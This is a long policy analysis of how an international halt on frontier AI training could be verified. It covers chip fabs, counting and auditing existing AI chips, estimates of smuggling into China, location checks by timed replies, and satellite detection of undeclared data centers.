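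These estimates apply only to China. Other countries outside the group of current suppliers have nothing like SMIC, CXMT or China's fleet of immersion machines, so a reasonable estimate for them is over a decade, even for 7 nm chips.

### Whether a fab could stay secret

In a joint halt, China's fabs would be under inspection, so a covert project would need another source of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect this to hold for some years. As the computation needed for a violation falls, smaller and simpler fabs would be enough, but they would still be easier to find than the data centers that used their chips.

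At its estimated 2026 capacity, SMIC could start enough advanced wafers for 40,000 H100-equivalents in two days, which weakens the argument from size. That much compute takes about 80,000 Ascend 950s, which contain 160,000 logic dies. If a fifth of the packages fail, the project needs 200,000 good dies. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm², and at a yield of 35 percent about 50 of them work, so the project needs about 4,000 wafers. At a yield of 10 percent, starting enough wafers would take a week.

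A total of 4,000 wafers over a year is about 330 a month, the output of a small pilot line. Even a line that small would be difficult to keep secret because it is complex. It needs a clean room, at least one of nearly every type of machine in a full-sized fab, a steady supply of parts and chemicals, and engineers who have run the process before. Most of those engineers work for a handful of companies, and inspectors could ask where any who left had gone. Immersion lithography machines are also easy to count, since ASML knows how many it has sold and to whom.

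China has been better at disguising the purpose of a fab than at hiding the building. In 2024, Patel and colleagues used satellite images and company records to map a network of fabs that Huawei controlled through other firms. One of those firms was building its clean room across the street from a chipmaker under American sanctions, and could legally import nearly all the machines that the sanctioned chipmaker could not. At SMIC, an automated overhead track carried wafers between two fabs, only one of which was on the American sanctions list. The press reported on the secret EUV project within a year of the prototype's completion.

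Diverting wafers at a known fab is thus the more plausible way to cheat. American officials already struggle to see what happens inside Chinese fabs. According to the House Select Committee, their visits require Beijing's permission, take weeks or months to arrange and are escorted by Chinese security personnel. Under a halt, inspectors would need to stay on site and have access to neighboring buildings, whoever owned them.

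Inspectors should watch memory most closely. Making 80,000 Ascend 950DTs would take only two days of SMIC's wafer production but a third of all the Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei can get in 2026, and that much missing memory would be much harder to hide. A covert project could use ordinary memory instead, as Huawei does in the 950PR, but its chips would be slower. SMIC's long production time also helps inspectors. If a batch takes eight months from wafer to packaged chip, even quarterly visits to every fab and packaging plant would give them at least two chances to find it.

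## Counting existing chips and finding stockpiles

Inspectors can check new chips as they leave the factory, but nobody kept a register tracking the chips sold before a halt. A chip may go from the manufacturer to a server assembler, then to a reseller or a cloud company whose customers use it remotely. Owners resell, move and scrap chips without telling any authority. Enforcers would have to reconstruct these movements from companies' accounting records.

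The stock is also growing fast. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter, estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Nvidia's expected shipments for 2026 would add another 23 million, so the total should now be around 43 million, even without other manufacturers' 2026 shipments. Most of the chips a count would have to cover are therefore less than a year old.

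### Why a coming halt encourages hoarding

Governments would need months or years to negotiate a halt, and buying chips would stay legal while they did. A government that expects the other side to cheat has a reason to put some chips aside before inspectors arrive. Companies have a reason to stockpile even if they don't plan to cheat, because they expect chips to become scarce. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia would add more computing capacity during one year of talks than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

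Chinese companies have already stockpiled in response to American export controls. Huawei obtained dies from TSMC through Sophgo, reportedly about 2.9 million of them. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for up to 1.45 million chips, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The actual number was lower because some packages fail, but even half the maximum would support 14 one-year training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

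Exposing the scheme didn't bring the dies back. A count limited to finished chips would have missed them, because a die in a warehouse isn't yet an AI chip, so owners would need to declare loose dies and memory as well as finished chips.

In the other precedent, Chinese buyers stocked up on foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States announced restrictions on it in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that those stockpiles, together with some memory smuggled in 2025, still support nearly 40 percent of Huawei's computing output in 2026. China also stocked up on immersion lithography machines ahead of restrictions, and those machines can keep producing chips for years.

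Governments could weaken the incentive by backdating the count, so that owners had to account for every chip bought since a date well before the talks began. A chip bought during the negotiations would then be no easier to hide than an older one. This depends on sellers keeping good records, which governments could require now, without a treaty. In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, Larsen (2026) asks whether any near-term action would make covert AI projects much less viable. Requiring sellers to record the serial number and destination of every AI chip seems like an obvious candidate.

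### How the count would work

The count would begin with each owner declaring its chips by model, serial number, location, seller and date of purchase. The company operating the chips is often not the owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use, and some large data centers belong to joint ventures. Operators should therefore file their own lists, so that inspectors can compare the two lists for each building.

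Enforcers would then reconcile the declarations with what manufacturers produced and sold:

unexplained chips = chips made − (chips declared + unsold stock + chips proven destroyed)

The subtraction works only if every figure refers to the same day. Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be an assembler, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Installation can take weeks or months more. The newsletter assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, so it counts only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents as running at the end of 2025, with the other 4 million still between the vendor and a working data center. An owner could hide diverted chips by claiming they were still on their way.

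Sales records also become less useful with every intermediary. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips through university purchases and transshipment. Nvidia's sales records would show only the first buyer in such a chain. Enforcers would also need each reseller's records, and would have to count any chip last traced to a dissolved company as unaccounted for.

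Inspectors would next count the chips physically, because an owner with 100,000 chips on record could secretly remove some and still declare them all. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 percent were missing, the chance that *n* randomly chosen positions all looked normal would be 0.99^n, so 300 checks would reveal the fraud about 95 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent were missing, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. They would also have to switch the sampled chips on, because an owner could print serial numbers on dummies. Owners who reported chips as broken or scrapped would have to hand over the remains for inspection.

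Sampling works only at sites that inspectors know about. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend intelligence operations to find other data centers that might house AI chips, alongside inspections and security cameras at known sites.

Finally, owners would move their chips into monitored sites. Scher and Thiergart favor concentrating computing capacity in fewer places and fewer countries, and point out that the location of the chips matters more for this than who owns or uses them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft requires consolidation. Owners may not have to move many chips, because a few very large cloud and internet companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and inspectors could presumably turn many of their existing data centers into monitored sites. The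 chips that do have to move would mostly come from smaller owners, whose chips are also the hardest to count.

Gaming cards and ordinary computers could probably stay out of the count. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government trying to substitute them for AI chips would have to use 5 to 10 percent of all the computers in the world, which it couldn't do secretly. If consumer hardware production grew to about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or redesign the chips to be useless for AI training. This reasoning applies to a project trying to train a frontier model, but the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP is so low that a room full of good gaming cards might be enough to exceed it.

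### What public records can already trace

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how complete a chip count based on public information could be. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million to a named company. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners, a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

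They describe the figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, because the totals match Epoch AI's estimates in that unit. The difference matters because inspectors count physical chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s by Epoch AI's measure, which compares chips' peak speed at 8-bit precision. Someone hiding 40,000 H100-equivalents would need to hide only about 17,000 chips of that speed, and anyone planning ahead would hide the newest chips available.

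"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did. Its researchers estimated how much each company owns by starting from vendors' revenue and dividing the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. They then ran simulations to express the uncertainty. They didn't have a list of individual chips, and their estimate doesn't cover location. Epoch AI's separate catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million, though its researchers were looking only for the biggest sites. A government with access to sales ledgers and tax records should do much better on both ownership and location.

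The figure for China is the least certain. Epoch AI counts Chinese chips and the weaker foreign chips designed to comply with export controls, but leaves out smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up every chip China has obtained by any route. A companion ChinaTalk article works backward from the computing capacity Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates are nearly identical, although no numbers were shared until both were finished.

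That is two and a half times Epoch AI's figure, and the gap of about 1.7 million is enough for 42 one-year runs of 10^27 FLOP. Some of the gap may exist because the estimates are for different dates, and the estimate based on demand could include capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. But smuggling probably explains a good part of it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has likely been large enough to significantly undermine American controls. Epoch AI's world total still includes smuggled chips, because a vendor sold them to somebody, but they are counted under the wrong owner, either "other" or even a named company that passed them on.

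A chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place, so the million unaccounted-for chips are a poor upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, although Koopmanschap and Barten use them as one. If the Chinese government wanted a secret cluster, it could take chips from the 1.12 million that everyone agrees China has.

Such estimates go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million in January 2026, and Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 was 5 million higher. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of how much capacity five frontier developers use. Enforcers could compare estimates like these with the owners' declarations, but they provide little information about the small and unknown owners who account for the rest.

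If 22 percent of a stock of 43 million H100-equivalents were untraced, as in the 2025 data, the untraced stock would have grown from 4.5 million to 9.6 million in a year. Investigators would have had to raise the traced share from 78 to 90 percent just to keep the untraced stock at 4.5 million.

### How much a government could hide

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, comes with the most detailed estimate of how many chips could escape a serious count. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. They don't stop all training, but they face the same counting problem as the parties to a halt would.

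The project's supplement on covert projects considers a case in which the Chinese government begins diverting chips one year before the deal and the United States carries out the project's recommended policies, both competently. Investigators locate most chips because the chips are in enormous data centers, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The supplement estimates that China could keep back between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This range, also quoted in the discussion of *Plan A*, is an 80 percent interval, so the supplement puts the chance that the true figure lies outside it at one in five.

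Several other numbers from the same project are consistent, though they seem to conflict until they are all expressed as shares of the world's computing capacity. In the scenario, that capacity is about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| Figure | What it describes | H100-equivalents | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% | Range for what China could divert | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
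| 1.5 million | Median estimate, before allowing for later detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| 500,000 | Covert project assumed in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| 98.5% traced | Chips the two governments could find | 3 million left over | 1.5% |

The median is in the middle of the range. The covert project in the scenario has a third of the median amount, still well inside the range. The 98.5 percent figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, and implies a remainder just above the top of the range. The figure is best read as a rounded worst case. The similarity between 1.5 percent and 1.5 million is a coincidence, since 1.5 percent of the scenario's stock is twice 1.5 million.

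*Introducing Plan A* also says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips under audit. This claim is much stronger than the supplement's range supports, because the range is a share of the world's capacity and China owns only a small part of that. China had 5.5 percent of the total at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's figures, and about 14 percent by ChinaTalk's. Hiding 1.5 percent of the world's capacity would mean hiding roughly a quarter of China's chips by the first estimate, or a ninth by the second. Removing that large a share of a national stock ought to be harder to conceal, which is some reason to doubt the top of the range. The same arithmetic means that an auditor who had found 85 percent of China's chips might have no unambiguous evidence of cheating.

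The test is also demanding because it requires unambiguous evidence. American intelligence might strongly suspect that a shipment was missing long before it had proof, and governments can act on suspicion by asking for an inspection. The median of 1.5 million also leaves out the chance that somebody discovers the chips after the deal, when the project has to house and power them. AI Futures Project thinks a covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be found eventually, though it is less sure of this than of its other conclusions.

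The assumption of competent American execution could push the answer the other way. The dies Huawei got from a single supplier, TSMC, which was supposed to be checking its customers, equaled up to 6 percent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. That is more than four times the top of the range. Huawei was caught, so the case wouldn't count as a successful diversion by the supplement's standard, but it kept the dies. Larsen writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The range is the best available estimate, but nobody has tested it against a real count.

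### A careful and a careless count

Suppose a halt began today, with a world stock of 43 million H100-equivalents. A careless count would accept what companies say they own and fill the gaps with analysts' estimates. If it did as well as the public data for 2025, it would leave 22 percent of the stock untraced. A careful count would examine resellers' books, check serial numbers at random and investigate every large purchase that couldn't be traced to a building. The table uses an assumed 1.5 percent for the share left untraced by a careful count. It also includes an intermediate case, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's million chips as a share of the 2025 stock.

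| Count | Share untraced | H100-equivalents untraced | One-year runs of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 22% | 9.6 million | 240 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 2.1 million | 53 |
| Careful | 1.5% | 650,000 | 16 |
| Bottom of AI Futures Project's range | 0.1% | 43,000 | 1 |

Most untraced chips would belong to small companies, universities and people who never answered the letter, so their total would overstate the size of any secret stockpile. But a covert project would need only a small share of them. The 40,000 H100-equivalents needed for one run are 0.09 percent of the world stock, so even a count that matched AI Futures Project's most optimistic figure couldn't rule such a project out. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 0.37 percent, and a careful count would leave enough untraced chips for four such runs. The 40 chips needed to break the MIRI draft's cap are far too few to show up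 in a worldwide count.

The careful count is still worth the trouble because it determines how large a covert project could become and how easily investigators could spot one. After a careless count, a missing batch of 40,000 chips would be 0.4 percent of the untraced total, and inspectors would have no reason to look into it before thousands of others. After a careful count, the same batch would be 6 percent, large enough to investigate individually, starting with the last company known to have held the chips.

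## Estimating and reducing chip smuggling

A count records where chips are on one day, but people could move them afterward. The best evidence of how many chips they would smuggle comes from the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. That ban has been easier to break than a halt should be, because for most of the time it has been in force, sellers could ship the same chips to many other countries without a license, and selling them inside China is legal.

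### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. It would account for about two-fifths of the 1.7 million gap between the public counts of China's chips. The median would be enough for 16 one-year training runs of 10^27 FLOP, and the low end of the range would be enough for seven.

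Epoch AI reached this figure by two routes. One begins outside China, where chips leave legal trade. The researchers listed cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations are probably wrong and a lot of smuggling never comes to light, so the total needs two corrections:

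smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling detected

The report's central values of 80 percent and 25 percent give about 900,000. The published median for this route is lower, at 530,000, partly because the model assumes that some chips in the two largest cases never reached China.

Nobody has measured the detection rate, which affects the result more than anything else. Epoch AI based its 25 percent estimate on research into tax evasion, where investigators catch about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they catch about a third. It argues that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. It allows for a rate from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper end), and moving from one end of that range to the other changes the result by a factor of eight.

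The other method starts inside China and multiplies the number of resellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 resellers in 2024. Their sales varied widely, so the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each. It then adds about a fifth to the total for buyers who import chips themselves.

| Estimate for 2024 and 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
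|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from chips leaving legal trade | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

These figures agree partly because they share a method. CNAS had estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed from its model to calculate sales inside China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips without naming the source. It is probably the same estimate, since Epoch AI puts the number of physical chips at 466,000.

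Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the list of allegations, and one of them, Megaspeed, is in dispute. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000 of them, which Epoch AI's researchers count as 111,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia has since visited more warehouses and says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips, but that Nvidia hasn't said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

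If Nvidia is right, the list shrinks to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that one Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than the list contains. Nobody knows how much those shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. Until investigators settle these questions, the wide range is a better guide than the median.

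### Evidence from trade records

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on the number of dealers or the detection rate. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce this pattern because an importer in China has no reason to lie to Chinese customs, while an exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide American AI chips, which have required an export permit since 2025.

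At about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the price in the largest American prosecution, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median estimate, through a single country. Adding this figure to the list of cases could count the same chips twice. Some of the gap could also have an innocent explanation, because customs records often differ when goods travel through a third place, and not every server contains AI chips.

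Shipment records give a much smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in roughly the six months to January 2026. At that price, about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain fewer than 450 chips.

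The C4ADS count doesn't contradict the larger estimates, because it includes only chips that the documents named explicitly, and smugglers relabel their goods. Chinese sellers have described disguising shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. The shipment records help identify smuggling routes, but they provide almost no information about the total number of chips smuggled.

### Weak points in the known cases

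The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the United States charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and others who worked there with smuggling AI servers to China. Prosecutors allege that about $2.5 billion of servers went to a company that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment identifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025. Grunewald notes that the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-center capacity when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total.

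Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million. Prosecutors there accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. A smaller American case, involving the company Hao Global, ended in a plea deal that covered about 1,800 H100s.

In most of these cases, as Grunewald observes, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. Megaspeed is the best-documented example. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), McGuire recounts that the company passed to a new Singaporean owner three weeks after Washington barred sales to any firm with Chinese headquarters. Four days after the transfer, it became a certified Nvidia partner. It had no customers,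 no experience running data centers, and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, but it then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Resale can get chips to companies that Nvidia itself refuses to supply. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he could not be held accountable for the companies his customers sold to.

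Enforcement also comes late. American officials put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, and by then a large share of the servers had probably reached China. During a halt, catching a smuggler a year after the chips arrived could be too late.

### More investigators and stricter sales checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, is small for this job. According to CNAS, BIS had roughly $55 million a year for enforcement, while smugglers probably earned $140 million from just three reported cases. The White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. CNAS expected fines to cover the increase. It also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, modeled on a US securities program that has helped collect at least $7 billion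 in penalties since 2011.

More investigators would certainly find more smuggling, and they already have some good methods. American authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But searching cargo reaches only a small part of the trade. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a consignment, falsely declared as electric components, that Malaysian officials stopped in October 2026. If the whole Malaysian trade gap was smuggling, that seizure amounts to less than three days of it.

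Checks before the sale look more promising, because the buyers in the large cases would have failed fairly simple ones. A seller could ask which building the servers are going to, whether it has enough power and how the buyer will pay. The Bangkok firm could hardly have answered the question about power. CNAS suggested that BIS deal with resale by requiring a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. These notices would also help with the count at the start of a halt.

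A newer US rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. The rule also covers data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing capacity to Chinese companies. Such rentals had been a legal alternative to smuggling, and none of the estimates above include them. McGuire notes that sellers have not needed a license to sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, a gap that helped supply Megaspeed.

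The countries along the route pay much of the cost of these checks. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers had stopped about half the financing for upcoming Malaysian data centers while the industry waited for American controls. Malaysia therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, though it might lose that reason if cooperation didn't bring the investment back.

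### Timing a chip's replies

All of these measures leave officials guessing where a chip goes after the last sale they know about. Location verification would let them check the chip's location remotely. In the version most researchers favor, a trusted server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.

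No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a signal from a server in Singapore reaches a chip and returns within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away, or 750 if the signal traveled at light's full speed in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a round trip by fiber would take about 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

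Real replies take longer than this because cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so the limit is loose and trusted servers have to be fairly near the chips. A slow reply proves nothing by itself. A data center in northern Vietnam could be closer to China than to the nearest trusted server, so even a quick reply might not show which side of the border it was on.

IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, judges in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that verifying chips' locations using only software is feasible and relatively cheap. Using only software matters for a halt because most of the chips would already be installed. IAPS also considers the method much harder to fake than GPS, though less precise.

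CSET's October 2026 study compared timed replies with in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and two other ways for a chip to establish its location: satellite signals and the networks it connects to. The researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria, and that none of the others met the security criterion. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did.

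The same researchers say that timed replies have serious limitations and that inspectors should still follow up in person. They expect the method to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but say its deterrent effect is unknowable. They think preventing all smuggling is impossible and aim to find and break up large operations. That goal makes sense for slowing a rival's industry, but a halt needs a higher standard.

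One weakness is that anyone who extracted the secret key could use a small computer in Singapore to answer for a chip running in China. Another is that a smuggler can disconnect the chip. Officials would then know that it had stopped answering, but not whether someone had stolen it or it had broken down.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This matters somewhat for export controls but less for a halt, because inspectors would watch how declared data centers used their chips and would need location tracking mainly to confirm that the chips were still there.

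The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering and build in security features, which may include periodic check-ins with a server. The act was still a bill at the end of October 2026, but governments could start work without it. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* selects methods that officials could put in place in about a year, probably less time than a treaty would take to negotiate.

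### Smuggling during a halt

Once production stopped, smugglers could no longer order new chips from willing sellers. They would have to take chips from the existing stock, most of which would be in registered buildings where each missing chip would leave an empty slot. They could more easily get chips from owners the count had missed.

In a joint halt, the United States and China would also both have some reason to police chip smuggling. China has had little reason so far to stop imports that help its own companies, but under a halt it would not want a private group or a third country to build a forbidden cluster any more than the United States would. The exception is a government that smuggles chips for its own covert project, which only the other side's inspectors could catch. A joint halt would probably also need an amnesty, because Chinese companies may hold 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents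 and would have good reason not to declare them if doing so led to prosecution or confiscation.

None of this applies to a halt imposed on a country that refuses to join. Its government would welcome smugglers, and conditions for smuggling would be much like they have been since 2022.

Scarcity, however, would increase the incentive to smuggle chips by raising their price. Chinese buyers have sometimes paid 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged, according to Epoch AI, and might pay far more if no new chips were available. At about $31,000 each, 40,000 H100s cost $1.25 billion. At ten times that price, they would cost $12.5 billion, which is too much for a criminal group or most companies but only about a quarter of what China's main chip fund plans to spend in its current phase. A dishonest employee could get $2.5 million for a single eight-chip server at the higher price.

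A short calculation turns a yearly leak into hidden capacity. If S is the stock when production stops and a fraction r of what remains disappears each year, then after five years

hidden chips = S × (1 − (1 − r)^5).

We can use today's stock of about 43 million H100-equivalents for S. Smuggling under the export controls suggests a starting point for r. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, or 2.4 percent of the world's year-end stock.

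| Yearly leak | Hidden after five years, H100-equivalents | One-year runs of 10^27 FLOP | Time until 40,000 have leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (as in 2025) | 4.9 million | 123 | 2 weeks |
| 0.24% | 510,000 | 13 | 5 months |
| 0.1% | 215,000 | 5 | 11 months |
| 0.02% | 43,000 | 1 | 4.7 years |

The 2025 smuggling rate is surely too high an estimate for a joint halt, because it would mean a million H100-equivalents disappearing from the stock every year without anyone stopping it. But to keep total losses below 40,000 H100-equivalents over five years, governments would have to lose less than one chip in 5,000 each year, which is less than a hundredth of the 2025 rate under export controls.

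The table also assumes that every leaked chip goes to a single project. Smuggled chips have mostly gone to many separate buyers, often a few hundred at a time. If a covert project collected a tenth of the leaked chips, a leak of 0.1 percent a year would give it about 21,000 H100-equivalents after five years, half of what it needs for a one-year run. A government running its own project could gather a much larger share.

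Stopping production makes a big difference to how many chips could be smuggled. If factories maintained Nvidia's 2026 output and smugglers got 1 percent of it, they would have 1.15 million H100-equivalents after five years, even if they took none from existing data centers.

Location checks would be more useful in a halt than they are for export controls. Governments could require every registered chip to respond to a daily check, and inspectors could visit the last known building of any chip that stopped responding. But they would have to follow up nearly every case. If faults or repairs kept 0.5 percent of chips from responding at any time, 215,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for, and a missing batch of 40,000 could easily go unnoticed among them.

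With that kind of follow-up, it seems possible to limit leaks from registered sites to 0.02 percent of chips a year, although nobody has tried it. Over five years, 43,000 H100-equivalents would leak, compared with the 650,000 that might be untraced on the first day even after a careful count. A covert project would therefore probably get most of its chips from those already untraced when the halt began, and inspectors would have to look for the buildings where it runs them.

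## Finding large undeclared data centers

A covert project that has obtained 40,000 H100-equivalents still needs a building for them. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100 and its share of the server, so 40,000 would draw about 40 megawatts (MW). Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which has to leave the building. If inspectors have lost track of the chips, they can look for the power supply and the cooling equipment instead.

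### What a large site looks like from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the parts of a data center that an analyst can identify in a satellite image. The data hall is usually the largest building, with a flat, pale roof. A warehouse looks similar but has trucks and loading bays along its sides. There is usually a substation near the hall. In the United States it is an open gray lot with transformers on it, but in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors. Backup generators look like rows of thin boxes. Cooling towers have a few large fans on top, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones that are visible only in very sharp images.

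Analysts learn most from a site's cooling equipment. Many factories have substations and generators, but few buildings of the same size give off as much heat as a data center. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, an Epoch AI researcher explained that cooling is a good guide to a site's power, which the group can use to estimate its computing capacity and cost.

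Satellites are better at detecting a data center during construction than afterward, when little may visibly change except the cars in the parking lot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. By June 2025 the first building was finished, and images showed smears of color on some of its cooling fans. The smears are a sign that the fans were turning, because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 there was water vapor above some of the cooling towers. Two more buildings were running by August, and Epoch AI estimates that the site now holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 MW. That is enough for two one-year training runs of 10^27 FLOP. Another part of the site lacks the cooling that AI chips would need.

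The first building at Horinger took 20 months from cleared land to operation. A covert project that started construction after a halt began would probably also be visible for many months, but a government that planned to cheat could build beforehand. In that case, inspectors could search archived images, which are easier to get than new ones. Images taken before the roof went on might show how many rows of racks the builders planned.

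Images also let outsiders check what owners say. Khazna, a Gulf data-center company, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15.

### Estimating power and chips from cooling equipment

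Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers get from a rumor about a site to an estimate of its chips. They start with company announcements, news stories, databases and social media. If these sources give only a county, the researchers search images of the area for freshly cleared land and for buildings like those the company has built elsewhere. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found the sites this way. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

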